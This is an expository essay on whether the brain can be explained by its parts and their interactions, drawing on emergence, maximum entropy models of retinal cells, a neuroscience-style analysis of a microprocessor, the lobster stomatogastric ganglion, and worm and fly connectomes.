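Singer made this point about leadership in *The brain, an orchestra without conductor*, a 2008 talk at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. In the abstract, he describes the brain as a system with no central coordinator and asks how so many separate operations produce a single perception or decision. When someone looks at a barking dog, for example, some visual areas respond to its colour, others to its texture and others to its movement, and the results never all come together in one place. Singer hypothesises that the cells responding to the dog fire in step, to within thousandths of a second, and that this marks them as belonging together.

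A personal blog post, *The Brain* (2006), objected to an earlier article in which Singer had used the same image. It pointed out that orchestras have conductors because someone has to look after the performance as a whole. It also claimed, wrongly, that no orchestra bigger than a chamber group does without one. The Orpheus Chamber Orchestra in New York has played without a conductor since 1972, although its players share a score and rehearse together.

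Morten Kringelbach and Gustavo Deco argued in an essay for Psyche that the brain has several "conductors", or regions that coordinate the others. They build on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of a "global workspace", a small group of regions that combines information and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. According to the Center for Music in the Brain's *New paper from MIB professor Morten Kringelbach in Nature Human Behaviour*, they looked for this group in brain scans of more than 1,000 people. They estimated how information flowed between regions during many different tasks, and found a set of regions that seemed to coordinate the rest. They then removed regions from a computer model of the brain to test how much each one mattered.

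These comparisons differ on whether the brain has a conductor, but none of the researchers who make them concludes that the brain is beyond explanation. In their study, Kringelbach and Deco try to explain the brain by its parts and how they are organised. Singer wrote in 2009 that neuroscientists were at the very beginning and had decades of work ahead, "but we know where to go". Pessoa comes closest to that conclusion when he says that the properties of interacting regions cannot be reduced to individual components. But he means components taken one at a time, and he offers his groups of neurons as a better way to explain what the brain does.

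### What one violin leaves out

Considered as sound, a symphony is a poor example of a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. Sound waves from different instruments add up, so the audience hears very nearly the sum of what the players produce. Recordings of every player, made during the same performance and played back together, will therefore reproduce the symphony, though a recording of one violin won't. Studios rely on this when they record musicians separately and combine the tracks later.

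The players' interactions affect how they produce those sounds. A violinist may slow down because the cellos did. To predict a new performance, a listener would need to know the score, each player's habits and how each player responds to the others. These are all facts about the players and their organisation, and a patient listener could learn a good deal about them by attending rehearsals.

The brain is harder to explain than an orchestra, partly because nobody has found anything in it that resembles a score. Neurons also don't combine signals as simply as air combines sounds. A neuron fires only if its total input passes a threshold, so the effect of one input depends on the others. Singer describes a cell C whose threshold lets it fire only when cells A and B are active at the same time. A researcher could discover this rule quickly by recording from all three cells, but never by recording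 from A alone.

In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette gives a better example for this argument than the orchestra. The membrane around a cell is made of fatty molecules called lipids, and it separates an inside from an outside. Even a large piece of membrane can't do this, because only a closed surface has an inside. Brette concludes that someone could study every lipid in detail and still not understand what a membrane is. He thinks people who build large, detailed models of the brain risk the same mistake, because they keep adding parts without identifying the relationships that matter.

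This is a good objection to collecting detail for its own sake, but the individual lipids do help to explain the membrane. One end of each molecule attracts water and the other repels it, so in water the molecules line up in a double sheet with the water-repelling ends hidden inside. A sheet with open edges would expose those ends, so it tends to close into a bubble. Biologists needed to know both what one lipid is like and what happens when many of them meet in water. Brette's own proposal, a model with a few lipids arranged in a closed surface, also explains the membrane by its parts and their arrangement.

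### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is emergent if none of the parts has it alone. It is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, and strongly emergent if it does not. A membrane's ability to enclose a cell is weakly emergent, since it follows from how lipids behave in water.

Memory can be weakly emergent too, at least in a simple model. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) describes a network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982. A network of four neurons can store the pattern "1 and 2 on, 3 and 4 off" if the connection between two neurons is +1 when they are in the same state in that pattern and −1 when they are in opposite states. A neuron that is on counts as +1, and one that is off counts as −1. Each neuron multiplies the state of every other neuron by the connection between them, adds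 up the results, and turns on if the total is positive or off if it is negative.

Suppose the network starts with a mistake in it, so that only neuron 2 is on. Neuron 1 receives +1 from neuron 2, because the connection and the state are both positive. It also receives +1 from each of neurons 3 and 4, because the connection and the state are both negative. The total is +3, so neuron 1 turns on. The same calculation leaves the other three neurons as they were, and the network has recovered the whole pattern. Anyone who knows all the connections can work out what the network will remember, even though no single neuron or connection contains the memory.

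Hopfield assumed that the connection from one neuron to another is always as strong as the connection back, which isn't true of real brains. Meshulam and Bialek concede that physicists' search for models they could solve often weakened the link with experiments. But Hopfield's model is still a counterexample to the general claim that a property spread across many interacting parts can't be explained in terms of those parts.

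Starling flocks are another example of weak emergence, although Pessoa uses them to illustrate systems that "defy reductive analysis". Philosophy Now's *From Birds To Brains* reports that researchers are beginning to explain the flocks by showing how the movements of individual birds pass information across the group. This explanation is about starlings and how they respond to one another, even though a biologist would learn little about flocks by watching one caged starling.

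The physicist Philip Anderson expressed a related idea in the title of his 1972 essay, "More Is Different". As Prospect explains it, adding components to a system can change what kind of thing the system does, as well as how much of it there is. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that scientists could use them to work out everything that large collections of particles do. He thought each new level of complexity needed its own concepts and research. If he was right, neuroscientists can't expect to derive a theory of memory from the chemistry of a synapse, but they could still discover one by studying networks and then check that it is consistent with the chemistry.

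Strong emergence would be a much more serious obstacle. Philosophy Now suggests consciousness as a possible case, because it is unclear why any amount of neural activity should produce experience. If consciousness is strongly emergent, a complete account of the brain's parts and interactions would leave it unexplained. But the problem would then have little to do with the number of interactions, since a small conscious brain with simple wiring would raise it just as much. So strong emergence does not support the argument from interactions unless someone shows that perception, movement or memory is strongly emergent too. Singer sees no sign of this. He notes that researchers can already explain how simple animals such as worms and molluscs behave in terms of the activity of their neurons, and that more evolved brains seem to work by the same principles.

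### Can researchers take the brain apart?

Even if the brain's abilities are only weakly emergent, its interactions might be too complex for anyone to work out. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes an easier kind of system, which he called nearly decomposable, where interactions are strong within components and weak between them. His example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while the rooms take much longer. A prediction of a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can therefore ignore the other rooms. A prediction over a whole day has to include the average temperature of each other room, but not the temperatures of the cubicles inside it.

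Simon thought that many complex systems are built this way, with components inside larger components. He also suggested that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding. His idea supports optimism about the brain only if the brain is nearly decomposable, and Pessoa gives reasons to doubt that it is. He reports that in macaque monkeys, about 60% of pairs of cortical regions are directly connected. Signals in two regions can also rise and fall together without a direct connection, because they can travel through other regions. Many of these routes pass through deeper structures such as the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the whole cortex.

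But near-decomposability depends on how strong the connections are, and the 60% figure reflects only how many there are. Pessoa adds that connections between more distant regions are weaker, which is roughly what we would expect from Simon's idea. A brain with weak links between all its regions might still be nearly decomposable, provided those links didn't add up to a large effect.

Philosophers who study mechanisms have a reply that does not depend on weak connections. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), and Carl Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), developed an account of how biologists explain things, in which a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does and how the parts are organised. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* uses scissors as an example. To explain how scissors cut rope, someone describes two blades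 with handles, the screw that joins them, and how closing the handles makes the sharp edges slide past each other. One blade alone cannot cut this way, but the parts and their organisation still explain how the scissors work.

On this account, an explanation includes how the components are organised. *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* argues that we have explained a mechanism when a description of its behaviour follows from information about its components, their behaviours and their organisation. The behaviour does not follow from the components taken individually. Mechanists can therefore accept both premises of the argument from interactions but reject its conclusion.

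Explaining the brain in terms of its parts would be harder if a part had no stable role at all, and there is some evidence that roles in the brain shift. *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, describes an animal that learns that a tone means a reward, and then that the same tone means a punishment. The signal from its hearing areas stays the same, but a region near the front of the brain responds to it differently. Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in the article that neurons do nothing in isolation and that their responses depend on context. He says traditional experiments held the context constant, which made neurons look more specialised than they may be.

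*Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* accepts that the brain is full of such effects but questions whether they amount to emergence or require neuroscientists to stop looking for parts with functions. A part whose role changes with the situation may still have a definite role in each situation. Pessoa's violinist plays with the woodwinds in one passage and the cellos in another, but anyone with the score can see which group the violinist joins in each passage. Mechanists would then have to find out what makes each part change its role. But if every small change of context produced an unrelated role, the explanation could not be compressed into one that anybody could use.

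The philosopher Aliya Rumana, replying to Mitchell in The Transmitter, shows how locating a function in the brain can help researchers learn how the brain is organised. Psychologists wanted to know how people stop an action they have already started. Brain scans of people doing this pointed to a region called the right inferior frontal gyrus. The location alone did not explain how people stop, but it led Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack to examine where that region sends its signals. They proposed that the command to stop takes a shorter route through the brain than the command to act, and so can catch up with it. Rumana calls this a partial explanation. It depends on an interaction between two pathways, and researchers reached it by first asking which part of the brain was involved.

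Zahid Padamsey's worry about models as unwieldy as the brain applies even to small circuits. *Neurobiological reduction* describes how Greenberg and Manor modelled a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomach of crustaceans, perhaps the best understood circuit in any animal. Their model had almost 50 linked equations. It showed that the normal rhythm needed a particular electrical current in the cells to combine with a temporary weakening of the synapses, but the model was too complex for them to tell why. To find the mechanism, they switched to a simpler model, which left out many of the interactions but still let them study the rhythm.

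### Three neurons and 302 neurons

Leaving interactions out is risky if the important ones involve many neurons at once. Suppose that neurons A and B each fire half the time, independently of each other, and that neuron C fires only when exactly one of them does. Four combinations are then equally common:

| A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | fires |
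| fires | fires | silent |

A researcher who records only A and C will find that C fires half the time whether or not A fires, so A seems unrelated to C. The same is true of B and C, and A and B really are independent, so recording any two of the cells won't reveal the rule. A researcher who records all three will soon notice it, because only four of the eight possible firing patterns ever occur.

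The example shows that an interaction can be invisible in every pair of cells, but it works only if A and B each fire exactly half the time. If each fires only 10% of the time, C fires in 90% of the moments when A fires and in only 10% of the moments when A is silent. A researcher who records only A and C will see a strong relation between them, but not why C sometimes stays silent when A fires. That happens when B fires too, which is in only 1% of all moments. Over short enough intervals, real neurons are silent most of the time, so pairs of real cells may reveal more than the 50% example suggests.

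With more neurons, the number of possible patterns far exceeds the number of pairs. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which form 302 × 301 / 2 = 45,451 pairs. If each neuron is either on or off, there are 2³⁰² possible patterns, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, which is roughly 80 billion times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. A worm could go through only a tiny fraction of these patterns in its lifetime, and nobody could list how often each one occurs.

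If only pairs matter, however, a model of the 302 neurons needs just 45,753 numbers, one for each pair and one for each neuron, which a computer can handle easily. Including every group of three neurons would add about 4.5 million more, which is a lot but not hopeless. Experiments can therefore partly settle whether interactions prevent an explanation, because the answer depends on how many neurons have to be considered together.

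### How much do pairs of cells reveal?

In 2006, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues studied this question in the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye (*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*). They showed films of natural scenes to a salamander's retina and recorded from 40 of the cells that send signals to the brain. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and noted which cells fired in each.

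Forty cells can produce about 1.1 trillion on-off patterns. At 50 windows a second, recording them all would take about 700 years, even if no pattern repeated. The team therefore concentrated on groups of ten cells, which have 1,024 possible patterns. An hour of recording contains 180,000 windows, enough to measure how often the common patterns occur.

Most pairs of cells seemed almost unrelated, with nine in ten correlations falling between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ignoring these weak correlations and treating the cells as independent gives wildly inaccurate predictions. Ten of the forty cells should then fire in the same window about once every three weeks, but in the recordings this happened several times a minute. One particular pattern in a group of ten cells appeared once a minute, although the independent model predicted it once every three years.

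The team then tried a model that included pairs. Many models can match the same firing rates and pairwise correlations, so they chose the most random one, called the maximum entropy model, because it assumes nothing further about groups of three or more. It gives the probability of any pattern as

P = (1/Z) exp(Σ hᵢσᵢ + ½ Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)

Here σᵢ is +1 if cell i fires and −1 if it doesn't. hᵢ represents cell i's tendency to fire, and Jᵢⱼ represents how strongly cells i and j tend to fire or stay silent together. The first sum runs over all cells and the second over all pairs of different cells, and the ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists use the same equation, the Ising model, to describe a magnet made of many tiny magnets that influence one another.

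Interactions make the cells' activity less random, and the team judged the model by how much of this reduction it captured. If cells A, B and C in the example each fired half the time and were independent, all eight patterns would be equally likely, which gives 3 bits of randomness (one for each cell). Only four patterns occur, which gives 2 bits, so the interactions remove 1 bit. No two of the cells are correlated, so a pairwise model still predicts 3 bits and captures 0% of the reduction. In the salamander's groups of ten cells, the pairwise model captured about 90%.

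The model did this with only 55 numbers, one for each of the ten cells and one for each of the 45 pairs, whereas listing the probabilities of all 1,024 patterns would take 1,023. It predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10%. The team got similar results with different films, with guinea pig retinas and with cortical neurons grown in a dish.

The result from Schneidman and colleagues therefore strongly supports the argument's first premise, since the activity of even ten cells could not be explained without their interactions. It also shows why Simon's approach needs care. Interactions between pairs of cells were weak, but their combined effect meant that no cell could be treated as nearly separate from the rest. Even so, the interactions could be summarised in far fewer numbers than one might expect, so activity that looks tangled can still be compressible.

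The model describes the activity but doesn't provide a mechanism. We can't tell from Jᵢⱼ whether two cells share a synapse, respond to the same part of the film or receive signals from a third cell that nobody recorded, which a mechanist would want to know. The model also looks better when it is tested on small groups. Even if all ten cells fired at the highest average rate in the recording, 4.5 times a second, a 20-millisecond window would contain 0.9 spikes on average. With so few cells active, interactions among three or four cells would rarely show up in the data. Yasser Roudi and colleagues argued in 2009 that, for this reason, the success of pairwise models in small groups doesn't show that they will work in large ones.

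### What happens with more neurons?

The first tests on larger groups gave mixed results. *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010) reports that the original pairwise models worked for groups of up to 15 cells. A year later, Elad Ganmor, Ronen Segev and Schneidman found that pairwise interactions were not enough to describe groups of about 100 retinal cells responding to natural scenes. They had to add interactions among larger sets of cells, but only a small number of these interactions, so the description remained fairly compact.

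Meshulam and Bialek's review also reports that, for groups of 100 neurons, a pairwise model can fit very well when the recorded cells are packed closely together, but does worse when they are scattered over a wider area. One likely reason is that scattered cells have many unrecorded neighbours. If an unrecorded neuron affects three recorded ones, the three will seem to interact in a complicated way even if all the real influences run between pairs. So some of the brain's apparent complexity may come from recording too few of its cells.

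Physicists also have a general reason to expect simple models to work. They can describe how a magnet or a fluid behaves without following every atom, because most of the small-scale detail stops mattering at larger scales. Meshulam and Bialek describe attempts to find something similar in the brain by grouping neurons, merging those groups into bigger ones, and measuring how the activity changes at each step. In some cases it changes according to a regular mathematical rule, and the numbers in the rule agree between experiments to the second decimal place. It is still unclear whether this regularity reflects a deep principle or has a more ordinary cause. Meshulam and Bialek say it is "emphatically" too soon to claim a theory of the brain.

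Other recordings suggest there may be a great deal of detail to leave out. Researchers often measure the dimensionality of neural activity, which is roughly the number of separate patterns they need to describe it. The activity of 1,000 neurons has one dimension if they always rise and fall together, and 1,000 dimensions if they all vary independently. Neuroscientists who study large populations of neurons often hope the number of dimensions will be small, because a few dimensions would be much easier to understand than thousands of cells.

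In 2024 Jason Manley and colleagues tested this in mice by recording up to a million neurons across the cortex. The number of dimensions in the neurons' activity kept growing as they included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off. This is evidence that a handful of patterns can't provide a complete understanding of the cortex. But 16 dimensions, which were related to the animals' behaviour, accounted for about half of the variation in activity. Those 16 might explain much of how the cortex controls running or whisking.

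The remaining dimensions had no obvious connection to what the mice were doing or sensing. They might carry out computations that the experiment wasn't designed to detect, since a mouse under a microscope does only a little of what it can do. They might also include much activity that makes no difference to behaviour. If most of these dimensions matter, Pessoa's shifting groups of neurons could be too numerous to catalogue, and neuroscientists would need a general rule for how the groups form. If most don't, a much shorter description could be enough.

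## Would measuring every part be enough?

Even a million neurons is only a small part of a mouse's brain. If researchers could measure every part, an explanation might follow, or at least become much easier to find. They can check this against four systems for which most or all of the parts are already known: an old computer chip that engineers have mapped completely, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and the brain of the fruit fly.

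### A computer chip studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, were connected. A simulation of the chip based on this wiring diagram could run the original video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore read the state of every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain.

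Jonas and Kording chose a chip because engineers already know what a good explanation of it looks like. A processor reads an instruction from memory, for example to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. It decodes the instruction, which switches on the adding circuit, then stores the result and moves to the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of smaller circuits that each add two binary digits, and these are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. They wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead someone who didn't already have this explanation to find it.

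The chip's three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip was only starting them up.

Neurologists have learned a lot about brain regions from the abilities that people lose after damage to them. Jonas and Kording tested the chip in a similar way, jamming each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and jamming any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But another 186 each stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

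No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose a transistor helps to carry the 1 when the chip adds two numbers, and that of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong needs that carry before it shows its first picture. Jamming the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong, although its job is addition and a fourth game might need it just as much.

Neuroscientists also look for a neuron's "tuning", the kind of stimulus that makes it fire most. Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the latest dot on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. If a dark title screen comes before a bright first level, for example, a transistor that switches on more often during the title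 screen will seem tuned to darkness.

The correlations between transistors were misleading in another way. Jonas and Kording took 64 transistors and found that most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet predictions that treated them all as independent failed badly. Schneidman and colleagues had found the same pattern in the salamander's retina, where it showed that the cells' interactions mattered. A retina and a video game processor both produce this pattern, so it reveals little about what the interactions are for.

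Averaging the activity over patches of the chip gave signals much like brain waves. Their rhythms differed from patch to patch, and the signals' strength at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Some neuroscientists treat such a power law as a sign that a brain is in the critical state Rust discusses, at the boundary between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording find it very hard to say that a processor is in such a state, and they regard the rhythms as by-products of the computation.

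They also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether region X influences region Y by checking whether X's past activity improves a prediction of Y's activity made from Y's own past. Some of the results were right, such as the finding that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Pitfall the method found no influence in the other direction, although there obviously is one, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told the true findings from the false ones. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes a similar failure in neural circuits, where the mechanisms that keep a circuit working despite changes in its parts also make Granger causality fail.

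Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Two followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real features of the chip, but knowing them is still far from knowing how it computes. The same caution applies to the 16 dimensions of activity in the mouse cortex that were related to behaviour. Matching a pattern to something we care about is a useful start, but it doesn't show how the pattern arises or what it does.

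### How much can a chip tell us about brains?

An obvious objection is that a chip is very different from a brain, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs while a transistor has very few, and brains do far more at once, but much more slowly. They also acknowledge that the parts of a large mammal's brain are much more specialised than those of the processor, which matters for the jamming experiment. A processor uses the same adding circuit for every game, so searching for the parts that belong to one game was likely to mislead. Damage to particular parts of the human brain, however, reliably impairs speech or vision, and neurologists are right to think they can learn something from this.

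But many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only a few thousand parts, one physical type of transistor and no randomness. The objection also does less to explain why the tuning and correlations were misleading. A part can be active at the same time as something without causing it, and this is just as true of neurons. Artificial neural networks raise some of the same difficulties, even though researchers can inspect every connection in them too.

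Another objection is that Jonas and Kording chose poor experiments. The start-up of three games covers a very narrow range of behaviour, and each game uses many of the chip's abilities at once. If the chip had only been adding, jamming its transistors would have shown which ones addition needs. Jonas and Kording agree with this too. They also say that if they had known processors contain adding circuits, they could have searched for one. They conclude that neuroscientists wouldn't understand a processor with their current approaches, not that they never could.

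Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, make a broader case for better-chosen experiments, arguing that researchers should usually work out what an animal is doing, and by what steps, before looking for the neurons responsible. They call the chip result "sobering" and see it as an example of how hard it is to infer a process from the hardware that carries it out. Marr had made the same point by saying that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. Feathers aren't necessary for flight, since bats fly without them.

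Their main warning concerns mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Researchers inferred that a monkey uses these neurons to understand the other's intention. But according to Krakauer and colleagues, nobody ran a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything, and people mistook an interpretation of the recordings for a result.

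They also give an example of behavioural work that helped. When a young zebrafish hunts, its eyes turn inwards towards the prey, which they don't do during any other behaviour. Researchers learned this by watching fish swim freely. They can now hold a fish still, show it artificial prey on a screen and tell from its eyes whether it is trying to hunt. Without the earlier work, they could have recorded a fish looking at moving dots but would have had no good way to know what it was doing.

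It is less clear how much this advice would have helped with the chip. Someone who studied Donkey Kong carefully would learn the rules of the game, such as what happens when a barrel hits the player. They wouldn't learn that the processor has an adding circuit, because a processor with a different design could run the same game. So studying behaviour can answer Marr's question about what problem a system solves, and often suggests a procedure for solving it, but finding out how the parts carry out that procedure still requires looking inside the system. Krakauer and colleagues accept this, and want behavioural work to suggest explanations that experiments on neurons can then test.

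### The rhythm of a lobster's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn, repeating the cycle about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. Because the circuit has few neurons and a regular output, researchers have been able to identify its cells, map its connections and work out how it produces the rhythm.

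Many studies describe the basic mechanism. One of them, *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* (2018), explains that a group of three neurons acts as a pacemaker, and that its bursts of firing silence two other groups, called LP and PY. When a burst ends, both groups recover and fire. LP fires first because the pacemaker acts on it mainly through a fast type of synapse, and on PY mainly through a slower type whose effect takes longer to wear off. This is a mechanistic explanation of the kind that Bechtel, Richardson and Craver describe.

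Researchers had to do more than record the neurons to get this far. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen recorded from three types of neuron in the circuit and realised, to their "horror", that nine wiring diagrams would explain what they had seen. They found the right one by killing neurons with light, singly or in pairs, and seeing what changed. A wiring diagram does not identify the mechanism either. In a later model with only five neurons, three quite different mechanisms could produce almost the same change in the rhythm.

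Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of such a circuit. They modeled the pyloric circuit as three neurons, one for each group, connected by seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of neurons. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, which makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. The strengths ranged from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron's voltage. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months.

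About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The team then measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as how long each burst lasted, and kept only the circuits in which every feature fell within the usual range in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These included all 150 combinations of neurons and nearly every strength of every synapse. Two circuits could differ at least threefold in many of their settings and still produce nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

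Averaging can therefore fail. Suppose a circuit works only if two of its settings multiply to about 4. One healthy animal might have settings of 1 and 4, and another might have 4 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a circuit with those settings won't work. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes a study that found 164 model neurons that fired a single spike in each burst, although the strengths of their electrical currents varied widely. A model neuron with the average strengths fired three spikes per burst. Biologists often have to average measurements from many animals, so they may describe an animal that couldn't exist.

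In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich criticised the 2004 study, questioning whether a large collection of simulations can show how animals build their circuits. The simulations show only which settings could work, and real lobsters might use just a few of them. Later measurements partly answer this. Marder reports that the currents and gene activity her group measured in the same neuron each varied two- to sixfold between crabs. That is a lot of variation, but far less than in the simulated synapses. One likely reason is that a real circuit has to keep working when conditions change, whereas Prinz and colleagues tested their simulated circuits under one set of conditions.

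Temperature shows how much this matters. Heat speeds up every process in a neuron, but some more than others, so a circuit that works when cool could easily fail when warm. Most randomly chosen settings fail this way. Yet nearly all of Marder's crabs kept the rhythm from 7°C to 23°C, though it sped up. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down differently in each animal. In crabs from 2006 and 2016 it had stopped by 31°C, but in crabs from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, it continued. All the animals look normal at 11°C, so someone who studied them only at that temperature could not tell which would fail first.

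Researchers therefore understand the ganglion well enough to explain how it makes its rhythm, but they can't predict exactly how a particular crab's rhythm will fail. They have also learned more by comparing many circuits than they could have learned from a perfect description of one. For example, the simulations showed that the synapse from LP to PY almost always has to be weak, and that the pacemaker largely sets the speed. Both facts would be hard to discover from the settings of a single lobster.

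*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* (2025) found that the modeled rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own electrical currents. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) used much simpler model neurons and again found similar rhythms from very different circuits. Seven of the 15 settings varied across more than 94% of their allowed range.

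### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Biologists published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, after a decade of tracing its neurons by hand on microscope images. They have since updated it and mapped both sexes. Yet in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) writes that the functions of many neurons are still unknown. He did use the diagram to divide the nervous system into ten communities of neurons, match these with broad types of behaviour, and suggest functions for individual types of neuron.

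In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel. They engineered worms whose neurons could be activated with light and glowed when active. They activated one neuron in the worm's head every 30 seconds and watched which others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. With a strict statistical test, they found a reliable response in 1,310 pairs, or 6%.

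The wiring partly predicted which neurons affected each other. Directly connected neurons were more likely to do so, and an effect became less likely as the route between two neurons grew longer. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs showed a strong effect where the wiring predicted almost none.

A signal from one neuron can reach another through several more. To allow for these indirect routes, the team built a simulation from the wiring diagram, using the number of synapses to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They then activated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair, the simulation scored below 0. The team also tried fitting each connection's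 strength, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, to the measurements without adding connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that a map of synapses doesn't show the signalling molecules that drift between neurons through the surrounding fluid. When the team repeated the experiment in mutant worms that could not release many of these molecules, the results agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. Even when a synapse is visible, its chemistry can suggest the wrong effect. One sensory neuron has the chemical equipment to inhibit its partner through a synapse, but it excites the partner because it also releases another kind of molecule.

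So some of the worm's mystery came from incomplete data, even though its wiring diagram was complete. The new atlas also predicts the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring does, which supports the view that more measurement will help. But the worms were unable to move and were less active than normal ones. The response of one neuron to another also often varied between worms, and even between trials in the same worm, while the atlas reports averages. Marder's crabs are a reason to be careful with those averages, since an average worm may not behave like any real one.

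Whole-worm models are still far from reproducing the animal. The best known, c302, is part of the OpenWorm project and simulates the worm's neurons and their connections. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025) reports that another group trained three kinds of artificial network to imitate the whole connectome, and that one kind did best. But the training data came from c302, so the result shows only that the network can imitate c302, not a real worm.

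Other models are designed for more direct comparisons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Activating each simulated neuron in turn produces a map that can be compared with the real one from Randi and colleagues. *From small brains to smart machines* (2026) describes a simulation that connects the worm's neurons to a soft body with muscles and to an environment, so that the body's movements change what the neurons sense next.

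These models still don't use everything biologists have measured. Moza and Zhang (2025), in *CeDNe*, say no common framework existed for combining the worm's wiring, gene activity, signalling molecules and recordings, and offer software to provide one. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) simulated the worm's neurons and grouped those that were active together. These groups differed from six communities other researchers had found in the signal atlas. The simulation left out signalling outside synapses, which may explain some of the difference.

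### Testing predictions in the fruit fly

Kyllmann and Keesey review the much larger maps of the fruit fly in *Connectomes* (2026). The fly has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm and 7,000 times as many synapses, far too many for people to trace with felt-tip pens, so researchers relied on artificial intelligence to help. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) describes the first map of a whole adult fly brain. Earlier maps covered only part of it, but with this one researchers can follow a pathway from the fly's sense organs through the brain to the neurons that send out the brain's commands.

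Researchers have used fly connectomes to predict what particular neurons do, and have tested some of these predictions in living flies. For example, a type of visual neuron called Dm3 looked randomly scattered under the microscope. When researchers sorted these neurons by their connections, they found three subtypes, each lined up along a different direction in the six-sided pattern of the fly's eye. They predicted from the connections that the neurons help the fly see shapes, and later recordings from living flies confirmed this.

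Another prediction came from TuTuA1 and TuTuA2, two subtypes of neuron that connect the two sides of the brain. TuTuA1 receives signals from a visual cell type called LC10a and inhibits another called LC10c, while TuTuA2 receives signals from LC10c and inhibits LC10a. If LC10a becomes more active, it drives TuTuA1 more, which makes LC10c less active. LC10c then drives TuTuA2 less, so LC10a receives less inhibition and becomes more active still. The same happens in reverse if LC10c becomes more active first, so the circuit should work like a switch. Its connections to neurons involved in aggression suggested that the fly's mood might control the switch. When researchers used light to make flies aggressive, the aggression did depend on the switch.

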